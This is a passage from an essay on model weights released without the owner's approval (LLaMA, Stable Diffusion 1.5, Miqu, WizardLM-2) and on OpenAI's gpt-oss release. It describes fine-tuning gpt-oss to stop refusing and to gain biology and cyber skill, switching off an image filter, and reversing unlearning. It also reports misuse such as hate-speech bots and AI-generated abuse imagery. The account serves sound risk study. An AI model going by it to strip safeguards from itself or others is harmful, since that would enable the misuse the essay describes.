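At first the models were awkward to use. Many people who tried them complained of poor, repetitive text, which Presser blamed on bad default settings in Meta's code. After changing them, he thought the output came very close to GPT-3's. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Di Ferrante, who had it working, owned a workstation with four graphics cards.

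Programmers soon overcame the hardware problem for the smaller sizes by rounding the weights. *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) included instructions dated 9 March for graphics cards with only 6 gigabytes of memory. On 10 March the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook, which he said he had "hacked in an evening". The program stored each weight in half a byte, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8.

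Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, described running both on his laptop by 11 March, something he had expected to be years away. The next day another programmer got the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token (a word or part of one). At that speed a 100-word paragraph would take over 20 minutes, too slow for most practical uses. The largest model still needed rented equipment, but one user reported running it on a single data-centre processor for $1.50 an hour.

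On 6 March Presser hoped that a clever research group would turn LLaMA into an assistant that follows instructions within a year or so. A Stanford team announced one, Alpaca, on 13 March. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The team started with 175 example tasks written by people and had text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model, generate 52,000 more with answers, for under $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these for three hours on eight processors, for less than $100. For less than $600 in total, they had given a raw text generator the manner of a commercial assistant. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times, though the students judged only single exchanges and noted that Alpaca made things up more often.

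Taori and colleagues released their recipe and data but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They acknowledged that bad actors could use the recipe too, but argued that once it was public, releasing the weights would add little further risk. They put a content filter on their public demonstration, then took the demonstration down because hosting was costly and the filter was inadequate. The Stanford Daily reported in *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) that Eric Wang, a Stanford graduate, soon published a cheaper version, Alpaca-LoRA, which could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi.

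On 30 March another team of academics announced Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) put the training cost at about $300 and claimed more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on a test judged by GPT-4 that the developers called non-scientific. They published the weights for noncommercial use. In a Hugging Face discussion started by edmundronald, *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, a user suggested that a torrent would protect Vicuna against a takedown by Meta, and another replied that a torrent already existed.

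### What needed the leak

Not everything that followed the leak depended on it. VentureBeat reported that Stanford had licensed access to LLaMA, so it could have built Alpaca, the best-known descendant, without the leak. Vicuna's developers were also the kind of researchers Meta's licence was meant to serve. Gerganov's program contained no weights, and a contributor to it, Justine (2023), told new users to request them from Meta.

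Licensed access did not prevent unpleasant uses either. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, set up the 13-billion-parameter model as a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which people prompted to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, he said that his copy was a legitimate download. If so, Meta had approved either him or someone who passed him the files, though the second case would stretch the meaning of "legitimate".

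Only the leak let people use LLaMA without Meta knowing who they were. They included hobbyists without an institutional affiliation, people Meta would have turned down, and people who preferred not to ask. The leak also let them share compressed copies openly, whereas Meta's terms would have required each of them to apply. The number of such people is unknown. Presser's "thousands" is a guess, and the 403 repositories in Meta's notice were copies of a script, many of whose owners may never have run a model.

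The leak probably also sped up work on running models on laptops and phones, because it gave programmers more people to test their tools. Meta's application process would have supplied some testers, but more slowly. The faster progress benefited everyone who later wanted to run any open-weight model at home, whatever their purpose.

### Predictions of harm

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by The Verge, wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, and a language model can tailor each one to its target. Willison was delighted to have LLaMA on his laptop, but he also expected spam, romance scams, fake news and automated radicalisation.

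Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position. Most of the public still could not easily use LLaMA, he said, but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 and had since co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worried that each widely distributed model gave people another chance to discover a dangerous ability nobody had yet noticed.

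The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were more sceptical. They observed that experts had long predicted a wave of malicious use, but said they knew of no documented cases. Their narrow definition excluded students' cheating and websites full of machine-written filler, on the grounds that nobody intended harm. Presser made a similar comparison with GPT-2, which he said nobody cared about any more. He conceded that a model connected to a telephone could try to cheat grandmothers out of their savings all day long.

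The first detailed list of alleged harms came from two American senators, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023), they cited two uses of LLaMA in the three months since the leak. Some users had generated profiles and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had closed its Alpaca demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca did not depend on the leak. On crime, the senators wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model. They were looking for reasons to criticise Meta and still named no case of fraud, which is some evidence that the wave Ladish predicted was not visible by June.

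The amount of spam that spring is not strong evidence about Ladish's prediction, because a phishing email doesn't reveal which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Criminals could also use ChatGPT, which wrote better than the leaked models. According to the senators, people had already misused it for malware, phishing and fraud. Even a sharp rise in spam would therefore not have proved Ladish right about LLaMA. To test his prediction, investigators would have to find the model on the computers of people they had caught, or compare fraud by groups with and without access to hosted models.

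### The senators' case against Meta

Blumenthal and Hawley had a stronger case about Meta's preparation than about the damage. They argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak because it distributed the files so freely, and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed what would happen if the weights spread. Meta had tested the models for toxic language, bias and false statements, and warned in its paper that these tests were not enough to understand the models' risks. But the paper contained no study of fraud or other deliberate misuse, and nothing comparable to the documentation OpenAI had published for GPT-4.

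As an example of missing safeguards, the senators noted that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. Meta had not trained the base models to refuse, so people who wanted harmful text had no safeguards to remove. The main protection was the application process, which failed in a week.

The senators asked Meta nine questions, including how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had tracked the use of LLaMA in fraud and spam on its own platforms, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the models on Meta's machines instead of sending out the files. Hosted access would have made this leak much less likely, but it would also have prevented some of the research for which Meta wanted to share LLaMA. The senators acknowledged that full access permits testing and development that closed systems do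 not, and that keeping AI closed could entrench the largest companies.

Developers of open models thought the letter unfair. Vipul Ved Prakash ran Together, a company whose RedPajama project was rebuilding LLaMA's training data so that anyone could train similar models. HeySoCal quoted him calling the letter a "misguided attempt at limiting access to a new technology". His project also gives reason to doubt that keeping the weights secret would have kept similar models from the public for long. Meta had explained how to build LLaMA, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, so others needed only the money to build a similar model.

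### The case that the leak did good

Di Ferrante thought open systems were good on balance because they kept OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only suppliers of complex models. Advocates also expected openness to let more people find flaws and to put more pressure on companies to fix them. *Runaway LLaMA* argued that openness would bring more benefit than harm. It also pointed out that, under a restricted release, criminals would use the leaked files freely while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence, as the Stanford team did when it held back Alpaca's weights.

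These arguments mostly support publishing weights, and defending a leak requires a further argument. A recipient who breaks an agreement may give the public something useful and still make the next agreement harder to reach. Biderman, whose own organisation published its models, told The Verge that if people did not respect good-faith attempts to share technology, relations between companies and researchers would become more hostile and companies would find it harder to release things. The leak also helped research less than it might appear, because academics could already apply for LLaMA. It most clearly helped independent programmers, who made models run on cheap machines.

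Biderman's fear was reasonable, but Meta reacted in the opposite way.

### Llama 2 and what the leak changed

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released the weights for Llama 2, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This was a unilateral release by the owner, unlike the leak of LLaMA by a recipient. Users still had to accept a licence and wait for an emailed link, but Meta now offered the models to individuals and businesses of all sizes as well as researchers, and allowed commercial use.

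The leak therefore brought public access to this class of model forward by about four and a half months. The leaker deserves some blame for any fraud people committed with LLaMA in that time, and some credit for the early progress on llama.cpp. After July, the leaked files added little to what anyone could do, because even people with bad intentions could get a newer model from Meta, including versions without chat fine-tuning.

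It is harder to say whether the leak caused the change of policy. Meta had favoured openness before the leak, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, considered open models key to its commercial success. VentureBeat reported in June that Meta was already preparing a commercial version, and that Zuckerberg had reaffirmed the company's "open science-based approach" to his staff. This suggests that Llama 2 would have been released anyway. But Meta had also learned from the leak that thousands of programmers would improve its models for free. The leak may have made an open licence look more attractive, or a restricted one look pointless.

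The tools developed for the leaked models remained useful after Llama 2 superseded them. Within weeks of Llama 2's release, Willison had published a way to run it on a Mac, in *LLMs on personal devices*, using software built around llama.cpp. People who had learned to compress and fine-tune the leaked models could apply the same methods to the new ones on the day they appeared. If Meta had kept Llama 2 private, the leak would have mattered far more, because the leaked files would have remained among the strongest models that an anonymous person could run at home.

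## Three releases without the owner's approval, 2022 to 2024

LLaMA apparently leaked through a researcher Meta had approved for access. Between October 2022 and April 2024, people with legitimate access to the weights of three other models published them. A business partner released one, an employee of a customer released another, and the developer's own research team released the third.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a partner publishes

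Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and at Runway, a New York maker of AI tools for video and design, developed the method. Stability AI, a London start-up, paid for the computing. The weights take up about two gigabytes, small enough to fit on a home graphics card.

*Q&A with Emad Mostaque* is Drennan's transcript of a session on 10 October 2022 in which Stability's chief executive answered users' questions. Mostaque said training the model took 150,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $600,000 at the Amazon rental price he quoted. He also said someone had leaked the weights after Stability shared them with academics. According to the AI Incident Database, the model reportedly reached 4chan before its official release, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it.

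By October version 1.4 was public and users were impatient for 1.5. Mostaque said that the developers had asked for more time because of "edge cases of danger", and that lawyers were still checking the project's transfer from the university group to Stability. He also said that the American congresswoman Anna Eshoo had asked for the technology to count as "dual-use", meaning that it has both military and civilian applications, and he thought a careless release would complicate matters. He added that 1.5 wasn't that big an improvement over 1.4.

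Someone asked Mostaque what would prevent Stability from closing its models later, as OpenAI had. He offered the reassurance that all but one of the company's developers had contracts allowing them to publish any model they worked on. "So legally, we can't stop them," he said. The contracts applied to Stability's own staff, not to Runway. But Stability was badly placed to insist on a veto over a partner's releases after giving up its veto over its employees' releases.

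Later that month Runway published version 1.5 on its Hugging Face page, and Stability asked the site to remove it. julien-c, a member of Hugging Face's staff, made the request public in the discussion *Legal issue(s)* and reported that Stability considered the model a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face knew of no agreement between the two companies, so it marked the page as disputed and invited both to give their accounts in the discussion. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that 1.5 was a continuation of work by Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU. He pointed to the model's open licence, denied any breach and thanked Stability for "the compute donation". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face removed the warning.

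Stability hadn't consented, but it isn't clear that Runway needed its consent. Björn Ommer, the LMU professor who led the original research, told Forbes that as far as he knew, Stability "did not even know about this thing when we created it". Mostaque responded that Stability had repeatedly described itself as a collaborator of LMU and Runway, as PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reported. One user in the Hugging Face discussion went too far in arguing that nobody could steal 1.5, because it descended from versions whose licence let anyone distribute modified copies. The clauses the user quoted didn't oblige whoever trained a modified version to publish it, but they do make it harder to argue that Runway had no right to share a model it had helped to create.

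Other users defended Runway, arguing that withholding 1.5 would have done little to reduce the risk. Stable Diffusion's safeguard against nudity was a separate filter that checked finished pictures, and people had learned to switch it off soon after 1.4 came out. A critic replied that Congress was already looking at the technology and that Runway might have ruined the prospects of open AI for everyone. Mostaque's own modest description of 1.5 supports the defenders' view that the release added little direct danger. But any political backlash would also have hit Stability and other developers, and Runway could publish without asking whether they accepted that risk.

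Investigators have documented serious misuse of openly available image generators, whereas the evidence of harm from GPT-2 and LLaMA is thin. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes several investigations. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford and Thorn, a child-protection organisation, reported that offenders were using such models to make sexual images of children, and had fine-tuned some on real abuse material to depict particular victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, analysed more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Stanford researchers then found hundreds of items of abuse material in the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 and many other generators. These findings don't show how much 1.5 added to the harm,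 because offenders could have fine-tuned 1.4 instead.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its page in August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. By then the model was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in a month, though programs probably made many of these automatically. Civitai, another model-sharing site, still offered 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. ZXC172 put an archival copy back on Hugging Face as *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Stability, which had once claimed the model as its property, told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained it.

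### Miqu: a customer's employee leaks a compressed copy

Around 28 January 2024, someone using the name Miqu Dev posted a language model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. The model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a Paris company. People guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a Mistral model shrunk by rounding its weights. VentureBeat reported that some suspected Mistral of staging the leak, because the company often published new models without explanation.

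A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The employee had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of what Mensch called an old model. Mistral had made the model for a few selected customers by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had published in July 2023, and had finished the main part of the training that September. The customer evidently had the file itself, not just access to a model on Mistral's machines. Mistral had not agreed to publication, and Mensch did not suggest that the customer had either.

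Miqu was strong for an old model. Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* lists a score of 75.5% on MMLU, an exam on which the largest leaked LLaMA model had scored 63.4%. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best public model, in most user tests. In some, it also beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a hosted service. Smol AI's *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint* went further than Mensch and identified the leaked model as an early version of Mistral Medium.

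Miqu scored 84.5 on EQ-Bench, which tests how well a model judges emotions in a dialogue. That was close to the score of GPT-4, which was still the strongest model by most measures. But EQ-Bench is a narrow test, and users had made most of these comparisons within days. The results suggest that Miqu was one of the best models anyone could download in January 2024, but they don't show that it equaled GPT-4.

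Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Mensch instead proposed an edit titled "Might consider attribution" to the leaker's page, and the leaker accepted it. A year later the files were still there, and the history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page still showed the edit.

In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one user called for the model's removal out of respect for Mistral and for fear that leaks would discourage other companies from sharing their work. Others answered that they would upload the model again or distribute it by torrent, and one repeated the advice to "report your ethical considerations to my download folder". A formal recall would probably have failed to stop the copying, as Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA had. By joking about the leak, Mensch avoided a fight with the programmers who used Mistral's open models.

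Mistral's watermark did not lock the file, so it could not stop strangers from running or changing Miqu without permission. A model watermark is a hidden pattern, either in the weights or in the model's answers to certain inputs, that the owner can look for later. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the owner can trace a leaked file to the customer who received it. Mensch quickly identified the source, which is consistent with this use, but he did not explain how the mark worked or whether it had exposed the employee, who may have confessed. Customers who know about such marks may guard their copies more carefully.

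The three leaked Miqu files were compressed to between 25.5 and 48.8 gigabytes, about a fifth to a third of the full size. A user called 152334H converted the largest file back to two bytes per weight. The conversion could not restore the detail lost in rounding, but it put the model in a format that standard training software accepts. Someone then fine-tuned it to make Senku-70B, which scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench according to its Hugging Face page, slightly more than Miqu.

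Another user repeated overlapping blocks of Miqu's 80 layers to build a model with 120 layers and 103 billion weights. The credits in Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* thank Mistral for the "original (unreleased) model" and recommend its official ones. Copies of Miqu's descendants were still appearing more than two years after the leak. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2026) lists 23 April 2026 as the publication date of one such copy, an "uncensored" merged model for storytelling and role-play.

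### WizardLM-2: a team publishes before its own company has finished checking

On 15 April 2024, a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models. The largest had 141 billion weights and was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral. In the team's own comparison, human judges rated it slightly behind a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and well ahead of the original March 2023 version.

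Microsoft removed the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an apology reproduced by Windows Report (2024), the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process well and had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required step. Such a test typically measures how often a model responds to provocative requests with abuse or hate speech. The team promised to complete the test promptly and then release the models again, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. The team held the weights legitimately and could presumably have published them after passing the test, but it had released them without its employer's consent.

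Other people copied the WizardLM-2 files within a few hours. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face before Microsoft took the originals down. Microsoft declined to comment. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* described how the company, which hosts open-weight models for customers, had just launched WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept the model online with the label "experimental" and ran the toxicity test that Microsoft had skipped.

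The people who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 also had a better legal position than those who shared LLaMA or Miqu. The Microsoft team had published it under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work, even commercially, and which the owner cannot revoke for anyone who follows its terms. The user alpindale reposted the largest model as *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, with the team's original description and licence. Another user posted the smallest on Hugging Face under the same licence and noted that Microsoft had taken the files down. Microsoft could have argued that the team had no authority to grant the licence because it had skipped a required step. Even if a court had agreed, the company would have had to find everyone who had a copy.

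The withdrawn models were soon distributed like any others. Ollama, a popular program for running AI on one's own computer, lists *wizardlm2* in its model library with 308,300 downloads. In July 2026, more than two years after the withdrawal, alpindale's copy of the largest model was still getting nearly 10,000 downloads a month.

Releasing WizardLM-2 before its toxicity test probably risked little harm, because such a test measures offensive language, not whether a model can help with serious crimes, and anyone could already download and fine-tune Mixtral-8x22B. But the order of events would have been the same for a more dangerous model. By the time the team ran the test, Microsoft could have kept the model off its own pages if the result was bad, but it could not have removed the copies other people had downloaded.

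### Every holder is a possible releaser

These companies shared their weights for ordinary business reasons. Stability worked with a partner that had helped invent the method, Mistral wanted to start serving customers early, and Microsoft could hardly have kept the weights from the team that trained them. Each new holder meant more people could publish the model, even if the company had good reason to trust all of them.

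Suppose that 50 employees of a company can copy its weights, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing them without approval in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 5%. If the company then sends the weights to ten customers, and 20 people at each can copy them, there are 250 possible releasers and the chance rises to about 22%, even though no individual is more likely to publish them. The company can vet its own 50 employees, but it may not even know the names of the other 200 people.

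Those odds have to include releases made without malice. Runway thought publication was right, so its decision is the closest of the three to the unilateralist's curse, if it was a mistake at all. Mensch attributed the Miqu leak to enthusiasm. The WizardLM-2 team agreed with Microsoft that the model should be tested but forgot to test it, so even a holder who accepts the owner's rules can accidentally release a model without approval.

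Each company could have taken a different precaution. Before paying for the training, Stability could have agreed in writing with Runway on who would decide about publication. Mistral could have kept the model on its own machines and sold access, though it might have lost customers who didn't want to send it their data. Microsoft could have required a second employee to confirm the test results before anyone could post to its public pages. That check would have taken little effort and caught an honest oversight, but it would not have stopped a team member determined to leak the file. These precautions work only before the first download. Microsoft reconsidered within hours, faster than most owners are likely to, but the model had already been downloaded.

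## gpt-oss in 2025: a release tested for its worst use

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained copies of the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and measured how dangerous those copies became. A year earlier, Microsoft's team had published WizardLM-2 before running a routine test.

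### Two delays and a release

OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model in June 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, he announced a second delay, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

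The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research at OpenAI, as writing that the model "can't be deprecated", or retired. Runway had tried to retire Stable Diffusion 1.5.

On 5 August OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, the licence that Microsoft's team had used. The models have 117 billion and 21 billion weights, most of them compressed to about half a byte each. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model runs on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and nearly equals o4-mini, one of the company's hosted models, on the main reasoning tests. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many home computers have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

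OpenAI argued that open models would help smaller organisations and poorer countries, and let governments and companies run AI on their own equipment. It also wanted the world to build on models made in the United States. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, described the release as a way for OpenAI to get off the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property private.

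OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document published with the weights, warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to stop refusing dangerous requests or to do harm, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or "revoke access". OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems after the release.

### Training a copy for misuse

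Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often the published version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that an attacker could modify that version. People had already published "uncensored" copies of many earlier models. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained separate copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They did not publish these copies.

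OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker as a technically skilled group with good equipment, access to specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a great deal of further training. The researchers used OpenAI's own best methods because they hoped to estimate the most that such a group could achieve.

Wallace and colleagues judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that defines levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology in July 2025, but had placed its hosted model o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity. A modified gpt-oss that was no better than o3 would therefore probably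 be below High too. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues did not train a copy for this because they thought gpt-oss was far from High and unlikely to get much closer through fine-tuning.

Removing the refusals was the easy part. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell almost to zero, and the model kept its other abilities.

### Biology: close to o3 on one test, behind on others

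The researchers compared the biology copy with o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards. The table summarises four tests.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight rivals | Compared with human experts |
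|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Slightly worse | No clear difference | Better |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than the best rival | Worse |
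| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Worse |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that o3 scored 1.2 percentage points higher than the modified gpt-oss on the test of obscure practical knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that the modified gpt-oss was one point ahead, but OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first. Some of the tests have margins of error of several points, so neither figure shows which model is better. On this test, a model that anyone could download and change was about as good as a closed model near the frontier.

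SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and OpenAI ran four more tests together. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio still found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall.

Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a web browser. The specialist biology training apparently contributed less. Removing refusals takes far less expertise than assembling specialist data, so groups less capable than the one they imagined might have achieved much of the same improvement.

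High scores on these tests do not prove that a novice could make a weapon. Most of the questions concern harmless laboratory work that resembles a difficult step in a dangerous project, and the model did worse than experts at working out why a procedure had failed. The researchers also acknowledged that they had little specialist training data and used fairly simple tools. They did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. A determined group might therefore have exceeded their estimate of the worst case.

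### Cybersecurity: little gained from further training

The researchers tested cybersecurity skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Extra training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error and left it three points behind o3. The researchers also set up five simulated networks that they expected a human professional could break into. Every model they tried, including o3, failed on all five without help.

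The original gpt-oss had never refused these challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

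These results did not stay representative for long. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, written in June 2026, cites Mythos, a hosted model that Anthropic had kept from the general public because of its cyber abilities. Mythos is not evidence about gpt-oss itself, but it shows that a reassuring result for one model can fail to apply to the next.

### What the outside reviewers could judge

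OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For example, it wrote a new test based on laboratory procedures that had never appeared online, so that no model could have seen the answers.

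METR (2025) described its role as deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to release the weights. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, but said this had not changed its conclusions.

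METR's main unresolved complaint was about the High threshold. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not show METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had recorded them. Outsiders could check many of the scores but not whether those scores should have stopped the release.

METR also noted a possibility that the review did not cover. A biology company with a larger budget might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the more capable model, which others could then modify. Each party would need only the skill for its own step.

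### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI justified the release with two comparisons. The modified model was generally weaker than o3, and on most biology tests some open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. The second comparison is an argument from marginal risk, which several holders of GPT-2 had made informally.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the argument into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their co-authors included Arvind Narayanan, who had doubted the predicted wave of LLaMA misuse, and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman. They measured marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as web search, and counted only deliberate misuse. A model that explains how to write a convincing scam email adds little risk if a search engine finds the same advice.

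*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists the six steps of the method. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and assesses how well existing defences deal with it. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open weights add, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

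Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of the studies had not clearly measured how much risk open models added. This weakened the case for restricting open models but did not show that they were safe, and Kapoor and colleagues called for better evidence. Wallace and colleagues supplied some by specifying an attacker and comparing gpt-oss with existing models, but they measured only test scores and did not analyse how well society could defend itself against the extra capability.

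The argument also depends on the benefits of a release, though even modest ones justify publication if the added risk is close to zero. According to Kapoor and colleagues, open models have practical benefits besides spreading power more widely. Hospitals and banks can use them without sending private data to a supplier, and scientists can repeat an experiment after a company has retired its hosted model. But some research also requires the training data, which OpenAI did not publish for gpt-oss.

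### Many small steps

As happened with GPT-2, each release judged this way makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose models that score 80 or more on some test give novices serious help with a weapon, and the best public model scores 60. Suppose also that every developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than three points above the best public one. If each new model scores the full three points higher, the sixth scores 78 and the seventh scores 81. No release adds more than three points, which may be less than the test's margin of error, but together the seven releases add 21 points and pass the 80-point threshold.

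Because nobody can recall the earlier models, the baseline cannot fall. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond without any single release making a clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored lower on SecureBio's tests. During the testing, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had no significant lead over them. Their release lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss, although the model itself was no less dangerous. OpenAI had not given the rival models the same training for misuse. They would probably have scored higher with it, so the marginal risk may have been even lower than the results suggest.

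Defenders of open release can argue that refusing to publish does not lower the baseline. If the developer of the seventh model in the example keeps it private and a competitor publishes an equivalent one a month later, the public gains only a month of safety and loses a month of the model's benefits. This argument works for a single developer whose competitors will certainly publish, but not for all developers together, since each would be using the others' releases to justify its own. Kimi K3 raised the baseline much further in 2026.

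Another reply is that defences improve too. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change with both the models and society's protections, and a gradual rise in that risk gives defenders more warning than a sudden jump. The warning helps where defenders can react quickly, for example by using the attackers' model to fix software, but it helps less with biological threats if new vaccines or detection systems take years to put in place.

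A fixed limit would address the problem more directly. In the example, a rule against publishing any model that scores 80 or more would stop the seventh model, even though it adds only three points. OpenAI's High level was such a limit in principle, and gpt-oss passed both this absolute test and the marginal one. But other developers had no duty to adopt OpenAI's limit, and METR's complaint implies that outsiders could not tell exactly where it was.

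### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Developers who cannot control a model after release can try to make it harder to misuse before they release it. One approach, unlearning, is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge the model already has. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, described research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. They considered it more promising to remove the dangerous text before training, so that the model never learns it.

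The tenfold gain in resistance that Bengio and colleagues cited in 2026 came from a 2025 experiment that filtered text about biological threats out of models' training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 2,000 long books. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no damage to the models' unrelated abilities. Collecting that much specialist text is far harder for an attacker than finding 100 examples.

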